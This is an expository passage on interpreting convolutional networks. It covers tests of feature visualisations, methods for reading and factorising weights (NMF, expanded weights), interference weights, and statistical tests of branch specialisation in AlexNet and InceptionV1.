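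Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each with a plain colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

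The people recruited online were right 67% of the time with synthesised references. Their accuracy was almost the same with photographs, with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important place, and with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images. Without references, it was 60%. People can get this far by assuming that the main object matters. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered was right 63% of the time. The two researchers did only slightly better than the other participants.

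The images therefore helped people little in predicting the effect of an intervention, and the synthesised ones had no clear advantage. But the square covers 16% of an image 224 pixels wide and can often hide a dog's whole face, so the experiment is a weak test of whether synthesised images help people tell an eye detector from a face detector. Some pairs of copies also differed little in activation, and people did worse on those.

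### Comparing the paths of synthesised and natural images

Even if people can use an image to predict a unit's response, the image may activate the unit through different earlier units than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised images for its final outputs, where it is known what each output should detect. The output for "cat" should respond to cats, so an image synthesised for it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats.

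For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations of pairs of images. Let S be the average correlation for two photographs of the same class, D for photographs of different classes, and V for a photograph and a synthesised image of the same class. The normalised similarity is

(V - D)/(S - D).

The score is 1 if the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class (V) as much as they resemble each other (S), and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of unrelated things do (D). With S = 0.5, D = 0.3 and V = 0.35, the score would be 0.25.

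The similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. In many middle layers, a synthesised image of a cat was no more like photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or aeroplanes were. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

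That conclusion is probably too broad. A synthesised image that isolates the cause leaves out the usual background, so it should activate fewer of the units that respond to background and lose some similarity. The missing background can't easily explain values near 0 in layers that detect textures and parts of objects, where something specific to cats should remain. The experiment also used only final outputs. An image for a hidden unit has fewer layers in which to take a different path, and the experiment doesn't show how far its path differs.

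Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can build networks whose feature visualisations mislead.

### What a maximum can reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues then asked when a feature visualisation can be guaranteed to describe a unit. They treat the unit as a function f that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the viewer the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two values. The viewer then has to predict f(x) for any new image x.

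Someone who ignores the two images can guess halfway between the lowest and highest activation and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem shows that, for most classes of function, no way of reading the images guarantees a smaller error. For every function in such a class, another has the same visualisation but activations so different that the prediction is off by at least half the range for some image.

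An image with only two pixels, x and y, shows the problem. Consider two units:

f = 0.99x + 0.01y

g = 0.01x + 0.99y.

Both f and g have a minimum of 0 when the pixels are black and a maximum of 1 when they are white, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. This could not happen with a single pixel, because the minimum and maximum would determine the whole line.

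| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict its value? | Can they tell whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is monotonic, convex or made of flat pieces | No | No |
| It changes by at most L per unit of change in the input | No | Only if L is small |
| It is one flat piece, with several input numbers | No | No |
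| It is a straight line, with one input number | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

("Flat" means that the function is linear apart from a constant. A plain ReLU network is made of many such pieces.)

These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible image, including noise, and every function in the class, including ones training would never produce. They don't show that visualisations are useless for real units and photographs, where people reached 82% accuracy in the easy task. But they explain why a better method of finding the maximum can't solve the problem alone. The sharp fall in accuracy on less extreme photographs is the kind of failure one would expect if people know only where the maximum is.

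### In defence of synthesised images

Supporters of feature visualisation can reasonably answer that the method's ability to separate causes that occur together hardly matters in the experiment with two photographs. Ordinary photographs of dogs usually show both the eyes and the face, so confusing the two barely affects people's performance. The experiment with covered squares was a response to this argument and found no advantage for synthesised images, but its squares were too large to settle the question.

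The method's developers never claimed that the images were enough. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". A synthesised image can suggest a hypothesis that the photographs would not, and even a wrong hypothesis is useful if someone tests it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the images for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as dataset examples.

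The experiments are still evidence against using synthesised images as the only description of a unit. Dataset examples are better for predicting responses to natural photographs, and they are easier to collect. Synthesised images are most useful when the dataset examples fit two or more explanations of what the unit detects.

### A checklist for a claim about a unit

Suppose someone has looked at the images for a unit and claims that it detects dogs' eyes. Four tests can show whether the claim is right. (A later section covers the combined evidence on curve detectors.)

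**1. Predict held-out activations.** Write down the description, then use it to predict the unit's response to photographs that played no part in forming it. These should come from all levels of activation, including photographs of dogs whose eyes are hidden. The predictions should ideally come from someone who has seen only the description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

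P(correct prediction with the explanation) - P(correct prediction without it).

For the synthesised images in the experiment with covered squares, this is 0.67 - 0.60 = 0.07. The survey also recommends measuring whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement).

In the covered-square experiment, agreement between participants reached a kappa of about 0.4 at most, so even people who saw the same images often drew different conclusions. A kappa of 0.4 means, for example, that two people agree on 70% of choices when chance would give 50%.

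**2. Controlled stimuli.** This test changes one property of the image at a time and measures the unit's response. If the unit is said to detect dogs' eyes, one could show it eyes without a face, a face with its eyes painted over, human eyes, and dark discs of the same size. Researchers should decide beforehand which results would refute the claim. If the discs activate the unit as much as eyes do, "dogs' eyes" is too narrow a description. If eyes without a face leave it inactive, an eye alone is not enough to activate it. Painting over or cutting out parts of an image can introduce new edges, so the set should include a control with the same kind of editing in an irrelevant place.

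**3. Lesioning the unit** means setting its output to zero for every image and measuring what the network loses. If the network uses the unit to recognise dogs by their eyes, accuracy should fall more for dog breeds than for lorries. Unlike the first two tests, this one tests the unit's role in the network. A unit may detect eyes reliably even if later layers don't use its output. Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and others suggesting that easily understood units are less important to a network than others. A unit may still be in use even if lesioning it has no effect, because a second eye detector may do the same job. Removing both units would then cause a loss, even though removing either alone does not.

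**4. Comparison with random units.** You can repeat the tests on units chosen at random from the same layer, with the same description and the same amount of effort. If "dogs' eyes" predicts many of their responses almost as well, it probably describes something common to photographs of dogs and not this unit in particular. An untrained copy of the network is another useful comparison. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that the units of an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance on their automatic measure, apparently because many depended on colour. A score above 50% therefore doesn't show that a unit has learned anything.

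## Reading the weights between hidden layers

Most of the tests so far compare input images with a hidden unit's activations. The weights show how the unit computes those activations, yet researchers seldom look at them beyond the first layer. *Visualizing Weights* gives three likely reasons. First, a hidden weight is hard to interpret without knowing what both of the units it connects detect. Second, many effects are indirect, because two units may affect each other across several layers or through a bottleneck. Third, there are too many weights. The third layer of InceptionV1, conv2d2, has 192 units, each with a 3×3 grid of weights for each of its 64 inputs, which makes 12,288 grids.

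### Labelling weights with images

To supply the context, one picks an output unit and ranks its inputs by the magnitude of the weights in their grids, usually measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). One then draws the few grids with the largest norms, using one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. A feature visualisation of each input unit goes next to its grid, and one of the output unit goes next to the whole set. A positive weight in the top left corner then means that the pattern in the input unit's image raises the output unit's activation when it occurs up and to the left.

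Ranking inputs by norm can mislead because grids with different patterns of weights can have the same norm. A grid with one weight of 0.3 and eight zeros and a grid with 0.1 in all nine places both have a norm of 0.3. The first depends on a pattern at one exact spot, while the second depends on the same pattern anywhere in the grid. The norm also ignores how active the input is. An input that often reaches 10 and has a weight of 0.1 contributes more than one that never exceeds 1 and has a weight of 0.5.

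If two families of similar units are connected, one can arrange the grids in a table with a row for each input unit and a column for each output unit. *Visualizing Weights* does this for curve detectors of different orientations. If each output unit depends mainly on the input unit with the same orientation, the strongest grids lie along the diagonal, a pattern that is hard to notice in separate plots.

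The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a show what labelled weights can add to dataset examples. Grey photographs that activate such a unit leave open whether it responds to the lack of colour or to something else that grey photographs have in common. According to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, almost all of the unit's large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). With a bias of 1 and three such inputs, this could be

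ReLU(1 - c₁ - c₂ - c₃),

which is 1 for a grey patch and 0 as soon as any one colour is strong. Negative weights alone could never activate the unit, so something else, most likely its bias, must keep it active when no colour is present.

A drawing like this is useful only if its labels accurately show what each unit detects. If an input unit responds to both cats and cars but its image shows only a cat, the reader will misjudge every weight from that unit.

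### One image for each position

One can also group the same weights by position. At each position of the filter, a unit has one weight for every input unit, and these weights form a direction in the previous layer. One can synthesise an image for each direction and arrange the images in the shape of the filter. For a car unit in *Visualizing Weights*, the upper images show windows and the lower ones show wheels.

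Synthesising one image per position is compact, since a unit with 5×5 weights and 480 inputs needs 25 images instead of 480 grids. However, one image per position cannot show that a unit responds to either of two unrelated things in the same place. If the top left position has equal weights from a window unit and a dog's-ear unit, the synthesised image may show a blend of the two or only one of them. The separate grids would show both inputs.

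### Factorising the weights

Another way to reduce the number of grids is to look for groups of input units that the output unit uses in the same way. *Visualizing Weights* recommends a one-sided form of non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF. One first reshapes the weights into a matrix. Each row stands for one position of one output unit, and each column stands for one input unit. The method then approximates every weight as

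w(position, input) ≈ Σₖ Sₖ(position) × Cₖ(input), with Cₖ(input) ≥ 0.

Each channel factor Cₖ describes a group of input units and how strongly each unit belongs to it. The matching spatial factor Sₖ gives the weight of the whole group at each position. Ordinary NMF requires both factors to be non-negative, which would rule out inhibition, so the one-sided form constrains only the channel factors.

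The following invented unit has three positions and four inputs:

| Position | Fine mesh | Fine stripes | Blur | Smooth shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | -2 | -1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | -2 | -1 | 2 | 1 |

Two factors reproduce the table exactly. The first combines the channel factor (2, 1, 0, 0), which represents a group of fine textures, with the spatial factor (1, 0, -1). The second combines the channel factor (0, 0, 2, 1), which represents a group of coarse textures, with the spatial factor (-1, 0, 1). The unit therefore responds to fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right.

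Without the constraint, one factor would be enough, combining the channel factor (2, 1, -2, -1) with the spatial factor (1, 0, -1). That is shorter, but it mixes fine texture with the opposite of coarse texture, which is harder to name or to draw as an image. Singular value decomposition, which a later section uses to look for hidden groups of units, does not have this constraint.

For a quick look at a whole layer, one can use three factors and show them as red, green and blue. Each position of a unit becomes one coloured pixel, so a 5×5 unit becomes a 5×5 picture. Red means only that the unit has a large weight on the first factor's group of units at that position, not that it responds to red in a photograph, and to interpret it one has to look up which units are in the group. *Visualizing Weights* suggests these pictures mainly as a check that units have learned some spatial structure.

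Factorisation also has drawbacks. A group can itself be polysemantic. The ReLU acts on single units, not groups, so a group's effect is harder to follow through the network. If each output unit gets its own factors, the results for different output units are hard to combine unless one converts them back to the original input units.

### High-low frequency detectors

The invented table simplifies a real family of units. InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. Each responds most strongly when texture changes from fine to coarse in a particular direction, and together they cover all directions. The network could produce this selectivity by combining earlier units that already respond to texture changes in that direction, or by placing units that respond to fine texture at any angle on one side and units that respond to coarse texture at any angle on the other.

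The weights fit the second way better. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* found that most of unit 110's strong inputs from conv2d2 excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or the reverse. The other detectors have different spatial patterns but the same two groups of inputs. Applying one-sided NMF to six detectors at once gave one factor for high frequencies and one for low. If each detector has nine positions, this replaces 54 × 192 = 10,368 weights with 54 × 2 + 192 × 2 = 492 numbers.

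The image synthesised for one factor shows a generic fine pattern, and the image for the other shows a generic coarse one. To check this interpretation, the researchers made artificial textures of a single frequency and rotated them. Each factor's response depended on the frequency and very little on the angle. In the spatial factors, the high-frequency group excites a detector almost exactly where the low-frequency group inhibits it.

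The high-frequency factor also responds weakly to bright green and magenta. This may explain why feature visualisations of the detectors show those colours on the high-frequency side. Someone who saw only the images might think the colours are part of what the units detect.

Unit 181 of conv2d2 fits the scheme less neatly than the other inputs because it already detects a contrast between two textures. If unit 70 of mixed3a used it to detect that contrast, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary lies. Instead, they follow the pattern of the high-frequency group. The researchers suggest that unit 181 may respond more to fine texture.

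The two groups are unlikely to be an artefact of the architecture. These detectors receive their input through a 1×1 bottleneck, which already forces their weights into a factorised form much like that of NMF, but the researchers recovered the same two factors in networks without this bottleneck. They also found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Groups that are easy to recognise could still leave out inputs that matter, so a further test would be to replace the detectors' weights with the two-factor approximation and measure how much their activations change.

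### Bands in the last layer

NMF pictures can also show patterns that extend across a whole layer. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) reduced the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 to three factors. Nearly every unit in these layers showed horizontal stripes, but AlexNet's last convolutional layer had none. The stripes mean that a unit's weights change from top to bottom but hardly from left to right.

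The researchers suggest that the bands may preserve vertical position, which is useful in photographs because the sky is usually above the ground. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its mean, so the final layer receives how strongly a unit responded but not where. The bands may encode vertical position in which units respond, before pooling removes it. AlexNet instead feeds every position separately into its next layer.

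Petrov and colleagues tested this with a simplified network. Training it on photographs rotated by 90 degrees produced vertical bands, so the pattern comes from the images and not from a software fault. Removing the pooling step removed the bands, but it also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, so pooling was not the only difference between the two runs.

When the network averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position, the bands unexpectedly disappeared from the last layer but remained clear in the layer before it. The researchers repeated the rotation and the removal of pooling on the three standard networks, which responded as predicted except that VGG-19 kept its bands without pooling. The bands' dependence on the orientation of the photographs is well supported. Pooling likely plays a role but is probably not the whole explanation.

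### Expanded weights

So far, the weights have connected one layer to the next. To describe an effect across several layers, *Visualizing Weights* uses expanded weights, the product of the successive weights with the non-linear steps ignored or replaced by linear ones. If an input i reaches an output o through a 1×1 bottleneck with channels b, the expanded weight at one position is

E(i, o) = Σ_b W₂(b, o) × W₁(i, b).

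Suppose i has weights of 2 and -1 to the first and second bottleneck channels, and these channels have weights of 3 and 4 to the output. The expanded weight from i to the output is then 2 × 3 + (-1) × 4 = 2. For two 3×3 layers, the calculation also sums over positions and gives a 5×5 grid of weights.

In practice, researchers let the software do the multiplication. They replace each ReLU with a step that passes every number through unchanged, and other non-linear steps with similar linear ones. They then compute the gradient of the output unit with respect to the earlier layer's activations. In a linear network, this gradient is the same for every image and equals the expanded weights. Researchers can use this method without knowing how the software names and stores its weight tensors.

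Expanded weights are mainly used to skip bottlenecks, whose channels are hard to label. For a unit in mixed3a_5x5, they connect the unit directly to the 192 units of conv2d2, many of which have clear labels. The ReLU in the bottleneck makes this an approximation. For units in the pooling branch, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* repeats the single weight over the pooling area, so a weight of 0.6 after 3×3 pooling becomes a 3×3 grid of 0.6s.

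Expanding weights can also simplify a circuit that has no bottleneck to skip. Unit 208 of mixed3b detects a centre without colour. Its five strongest inputs in mixed3a all distinguish black-and-white from colour, and one has to compare their grids to see their combined effect. The expanded weights to conv2d2 show directly that colour in the centre inhibits the unit.

Over many layers, expanded weights often form smooth blobs that *Visualizing Weights* compares to electron orbitals. Nobody knows how to interpret them. Some of the smoothness may come from the multiplication. For example, applying the filter (1, 1, 1) twice is equivalent to applying the smoother filter (1, 2, 3, 2, 1) once.

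### Effects that cancel

Ignoring the ReLU can hide a strong effect completely. Let h be a unit's input signal, which can be positive or negative, and let

A = ReLU(h), B = ReLU(-h), C = A + B.

If h is 3, then A is 3, B is 0 and C is 3. If h is -3, then A is 0, B is 3 and C is 3. So C responds to every value of h except 0. With the ReLUs removed, A = h and B = -h, and the expanded weight from h to C is 1 - 1 = 0, which would make it look in the drawing as if h has no effect on C.

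The same happens with the vertical-edge filter and its mirror image from the first section, because the two add up to a grid of zeros. Expanded weights from the pixels would also hide much of what the complex Gabor units in conv2d1 detect.

*Visualizing Weights* describes the same failure for boundary detectors. Unit 345 of mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries, and high-low frequency detectors excite it whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. Unit 89 of conv2d2 responds to fine texture and has strong weights to these detectors. At each position, it excites the detectors that respond to fine texture there and inhibits those that respond to coarse texture there. These effects cancel, so the expanded weights from unit 89 to unit 345 are close to zero. Someone who looked only at the expanded weights would wrongly conclude that fine texture doesn't influence the boundary detector.

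Factorisation can also hide opposing cases. Basic NMF on a boundary detector groups the high-to-low and low-to-high detectors together, because the unit uses both in the same way.

To detect a cancellation, one can add up positive and negative effects separately, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does when it linearises connections. In the example with C, this gives 1 and -1 instead of 0. One can also keep the ReLUs and compute the gradient for a particular image, or look for the largest gradient that any image can produce. *Visualizing Weights* mentions both gradient methods and suggests factorising the gradients from many images to find the main cases, but does not develop these methods.

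The reverse error occurs when a large expanded weight has no effect. If A = ReLU(h - 10) and h never exceeds 5, A is always 0. The expanded weight from h to A is still 1 because linearising the network discards the threshold, so a reader cannot tell from the weights alone that this path is never active.

### How much the small weights matter

People who visualise weights usually show only the few largest. *Visualizing Weights* warns that this leaves out a long tail of small weights, and that nobody knows how much they matter. If a thousand inputs with weights of 0.01 are all active at 1, they contribute 10 in total, ten times as much as one equally active input with a weight of 1. If half of those small weights are negative, the total could be close to 0. The total also depends on which inputs are active together, which the weights don't show.

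Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, measured how much of a unit's behaviour survives without most of the weights behind it. They scored every grid on the paths from the pixels to the unit, set the lowest-scoring grids to zero without retraining, and compared the unit's activations on 2,000 photographs before and after. They did this for 60 units in each of five networks. One of their scores averages

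|a × ∂f/∂a|

over positions, where a is what a single grid contributes to an activation map and f is the activity of the unit under study. This is the size of the grid's attribution. Removing grids by such scores preserved the activations better than removing those with the smallest weights. A grid with large weights may matter to the network's other units but reach this one only through a weak connection.

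Units differed greatly in how many grids they could lose. One unit in AlexNet's third layer had activations that stayed highly correlated with the originals when only 13 of its 12,864 grids remained. It mainly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre, though its feature visualisation had looked far more complex. Other units deteriorated quickly as grids were removed. Because the correlation was measured over random photographs, a unit could also lose its response to something rare and still score well.

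*Visualizing Weights* suggests that small weights may matter most in polysemantic units. Hamblin and colleagues studied one such unit in AlexNet, which responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. They found one set of grids that preserved the response to terriers but not to cylinders, and another that preserved the response to cylinders but not to terriers. The sets shared most of their grids in the first layer but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead split the same photographs into two random halves, the resulting sets were nearly the same. The two responses therefore have largely separate causes, and grids that look unimportant for one may be essential for the other.

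### Interference weights

Some weights, even large ones, may serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain how superposition could produce them. Suppose a layer with only two units has to pass on three features, and represents them as directions of length 1, 120 degrees apart. If the next layer reads each feature along its own direction, the weight from feature i to feature j is the dot product of their directions, dᵢ · dⱼ. The network needs the weight of 1 from each feature to itself. The weights of -0.5 between different features serve no purpose and exist only because three directions cannot all be perpendicular in two dimensions.

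If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the other two receive -0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the interference does no harm. If the first two are both present, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1, which a network can tolerate if features seldom occur together. But a researcher who correctly finds the three features and draws the weights between them will see six connections that are not part of any useful computation.

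Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define such interference. One compares the observed weights with those the network would have if every feature had its own unit. The other removes a single weight and counts it as interference if the loss, the quantity that training reduces, does not rise. Both take a lot of computation because ten million features can have up to 100 trillion weights between them.

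In one of the researchers' simplest models, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were similar in two training runs with different random starts, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size threshold could not separate them. The researchers call the note very preliminary and ask readers to give its claims low confidence.

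*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a sequel by Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer that predicts the next piece of a text. The researchers expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between text pieces, learned features and predictions. For the piece "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight favours "utions" as the continuation. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect, though other paths through the model usually outweigh it.

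Turner and colleagues call a weight effective if it changes the predictions and helpful if removing it raises the loss. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights were the useful ones for a feature that responds to Chinese text, while for a feature that responds mainly to French word endings, the largest weights were associated with Arabic script.

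Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability the model typically gives to the correct continuation by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, lowering that probability by about 7%, and still left some 50 million weights, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers estimate that close to half of all the expanded weights help at least slightly, so they doubt that a better score would make the network much easier to read, but they think different features might.

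*Visualizing Weights* expressed hope in 2021 that networks with mostly zero weights would avoid the problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained to have such weights, and gives preliminary results on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one so that the sparse model can stand in for the dense one. The sparse models are easier to interpret but less capable. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, which found that the small circuits extracted from sparse models can misrepresent what the model computes.

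The evidence on interference comes from toy models and a tiny language model, so its extent in image classifiers is unknown. Hamblin and colleagues' result also suggests that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance in image classifiers. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) derives a graph of concepts in vision transformers from the weights between learned features. If those features overlap, some strong connections in the graph could be interference. Finding out would require removing those connections and measuring the loss.

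## Testing whether parallel branches specialise

Once researchers have labelled many of a layer's units, they can count how many of each kind are in each branch. *Branch Specialization* uses random scatter as the baseline, because in an ordinary layer a given feature is as likely to end up in one unit as in any other.

### The test in steps

1. Sort the units into families, such as curve detectors or colour detectors, without knowing which branch each unit belongs to.
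2. Count the members of each family in each branch.
3. Divide the branch's share of the family by its share of the layer's units. Random scatter gives 1 on average.
4. Work out how often random scatter would give a count at least as high.
5. Train the network again from different random weights and repeat the count with the same definitions of the families.

To hide the branch in step 1, one can shuffle the units and cut all dataset-example crops to the same width. A unit's number reveals its branch, because units are normally ordered 1×1 first, then 3×3, 5×5 and pooling. In mixed3b, for example, the 5×5 units are numbers 320 to 415. Dataset examples can also reveal the branch, because units with larger filters have wider crops.

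As an example of steps 2 to 4, suppose mixed3b had 20 units for some texture and 8 of them were in the 5×5 branch. That is 40% of the family in a branch with 20% of the units, a ratio of 2. If the family's units were scattered at random, 8 or more would land in that branch about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of specialisation in a layer with a dozen families and four branches, because if each of the 48 combinations of family and branch had a 3% chance of looking this uneven, one or two would do so by chance.

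The width of a branch also limits how clear the result can be. Each of AlexNet's two branches has half of a layer's units, so the ratio can't exceed 2, while it can reach 5 in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b and 8 in that of mixed3a. *Branch Specialization* notes that specialisation in later layers tends to be clear only where a branch is a small fraction of the layer. The paper attributes this to a small branch being able to concentrate on a small subset of the features, but part of the reason may be that the same tendency is harder to see in a wide branch.

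### AlexNet's colour split

The test is easiest to run on AlexNet's first layer, because the colours of its filters can be seen directly. Each GPU held 48 of the 96 filters. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the filters on one GPU as largely colour-agnostic and those on the other as largely colour-specific. They write that this split appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which GPU got which kind could vary.

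Before training, the two halves of the first layer differ only in their random weights. Each has 48 filters of size 11×11 and receives the whole colour image, so filter size and branch width cannot explain the split. The halves are separated only by their connections to the second layer, where each unit receives input from just the 48 filters on its own GPU. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attribute the specialisation to this restricted connectivity.

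Repeating the count on retrained copies requires matching the branches by content. If the colour filters ended up on the first GPU in five runs and on the second in the other five, each GPU would average half of them, and a perfect split would look like no split. Averaging how uneven each run is avoids this problem.

Neither paper gives the number of colour filters on each GPU or the number of runs. To count them, one needs a rule that doesn't depend on the branch. For example, let r, g and b be the red, green and blue weights at one position of a filter and m their mean. Then

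colour share = Σ [(r - m)² + (g - m)² + (b - m)²] / Σ (r² + g² + b²),

with both sums over all positions. A position with weights of 0.2 for all three colours contributes nothing to the top sum, so a filter made only of such positions scores 0. If the weights are 0.2, 0 and -0.2 everywhere, the score is 1. Suppose half of the 96 filters scored above some threshold. Random scatter would put 30 or more of these 48 on the same GPU about one time in forty, but 40 or more only about five times in a hundred billion. An uneven split that is obvious to the eye is therefore unlikely to be an accident, even in a single run.

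*Branch Specialization* also includes synthesised images for the second layer, which show the same division. This is weaker evidence than the division in the first layer, because a second-layer unit can hardly detect colour when nearly all of its 48 inputs are insensitive to it.

The researchers also report that the split recurs when they retrain AlexNet, when they train other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, and when they train on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. No other case of branch specialisation has been reproduced under so many conditions.

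### The faint pattern in AlexNet's later layers

AlexNet's third layer takes input from both GPUs, but each unit in the fourth and fifth layers takes input only from the previous layer's units on its own GPU. The third layer is therefore much like the first, in that all its units have access to the same inputs but send their outputs only to their own GPU. One might expect it to split cleanly between the GPUs too.

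*Branch Specialization* reports a very subtle pattern there. There seem to be dozens of small clusters of similar units, each in one branch, rather than one overall division. The researchers say it is hard to be confident that they aren't seeing patterns in noise.

A rough calculation supports their caution. The third layer has 384 units, half of them on each GPU. Four similar units placed at random would all be on the same GPU about 12% of the time. So about five of 40 such clusters would each be on a single GPU by chance, and anyone browsing the layer would notice those five more than the mixed ones.

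Counting all the clusters together would be a much better test. If 20 of the 40 lay entirely in one branch, random scatter would be a poor explanation, even though no single cluster would prove anything. Someone who could not see the branches would have to choose the clusters, because it is easy to leave out a unit that lies in a different branch from the rest. *Branch Specialization* gives no such count, so specialisation in these layers remains possible but has not been properly tested.

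### Black-and-white and curve units in InceptionV1

For InceptionV1, the catalogue of early units already provides families to count. *Branch Specialization* gives complete counts for two of them, both in the smallest of the three convolutional branches:

| | mixed3a_5x5 | mixed3b_5x5 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the branch | 32 of 256 | 96 of 480 |
| Family | black-and-white versus colour | curve-related |
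| Members in the branch | 9 of 9 | 30 of 30 |
| Members expected by chance | 1.1 | 6 |
| Highest possible ratio, reached here | 8 | 5 |

The units in the first family respond differently to coloured and colourless regions. Those in the second detect curves, double curves, circles, spirals, S-shapes and related patterns.

To find the odds for the first family, imagine choosing nine of mixed3a's 256 units at random. There are C(256, 9) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and C(32, 9) of them use only units from the 5×5 branch. The probability is

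C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) = 32/256 × 31/255 × ... × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

The same calculation for the curve-related units gives

C(96, 30) / C(480, 30) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³.

These agree with the limits that *Branch Specialization* states, less than 1 in 10⁸ and less than 1 in 10²⁰.

The two families are the extreme cases, but the branches also specialise more broadly. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch specialises in colour detection generally. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch has a disproportionate number of detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, and does not specialise in colour. Many of these detectors share components with the curve detectors, which suggests that units end up in the same branch partly because they can use the same intermediate results. Several units from earlier sections belong to mixed3b_5x5, including the boundary detectors 345 and 376 and the whisker detector 372.

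The 5×5 branch of mixed4a, one block later, appears to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. This description is based on looking through the branch. No full catalogue of the layer exists, so the researchers could not count what share of such units lies in other branches, where they might be just as common.

### Why the odds overstate the case

Researchers first noticed the pattern while browsing units in an early version of Microscope, a tool that displays all the units of a layer, and then reported the most striking families. The calculation, however, treats the families as if they were chosen before anyone looked at the branches.

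Having many combinations of family and branch to choose from makes little difference. Even if the researchers had picked the best of a hundred, the odds for the first family would rise only to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Which units are counted in each family matters more. Suppose three borderline units outside the 5×5 branch also respond to the absence of colour, but the catalogue lists them under another family. Then 9 of the first family's 12 units would be in the 5×5 branch, and the chance of at least nine would be about 4 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 170 times as high. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation for the first family if a few labels were doubtful, and for the second if many more were.

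The labels may also be partly circular. The researchers who catalogued the units looked at each unit's weights as well as its images. Units in the same branch get their input through the same bottleneck, so their expanded weights may look alike for that reason. If this similarity made the researchers more willing to put two units in the same family, the families would partly follow the branches by construction. Having a second person sort the units from shuffled images alone could rule this out.

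A different problem is that the calculation assumes each unit lands independently. Related units probably do not. Once a branch contains the components of a curve detector, a second curve detector is cheaper to build there than elsewhere. Suppose the 30 curve-related units formed in five groups of six, and each group ended up in one branch together. The chance that all five groups chose the 5×5 branch would be about

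0.2⁵ = 0.0003,

not 2 × 10⁻²³. If all 30 formed as a single group, the chance would be 0.2.

Such grouping is itself a kind of specialisation, so it doesn't support the idea that units scatter at random. The tiny probabilities are good evidence against random scatter in this one trained network. They are much weaker evidence about why the group is in the 5×5 branch, or whether it would form there again if the network were retrained, because the whole network may count as a single trial for those questions.

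Each additional trained copy of the network provides an independent trial. If a family gathered in a random branch each time, with a 20% chance of it being the 5×5 branch, the probability of it gathering there in all ten runs would be about one in ten million. Researchers could also define the families using the first network and apply them unchanged to the others, so that the families are not chosen after seeing the results from those networks.

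AlexNet's colour split has passed a test of this kind, though without published counts. The evidence for InceptionV1 is weaker. The 9 of 9 and 30 of 30 counts both come from one trained copy of the network. *Branch Specialization* says curve branches are quite common in other networks, but calls this anecdotal and says mixed3b_5x5 is the only one the researchers have characterised carefully.

### Filter size as another explanation

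The 5×5 branches have larger filters and fewer units than the other branches, which *Branch Specialization* raises as a confounding factor. Curve detectors may gather in mixed3b_5x5 simply because curves are large. A unit there can cover a region up to 91 pixels wide, compared with 75 in the 3×3 branch and 59 in the 1×1 branch. If so, each feature would end up in the branch whose filter size suits it, and the separation between branches would play no part.

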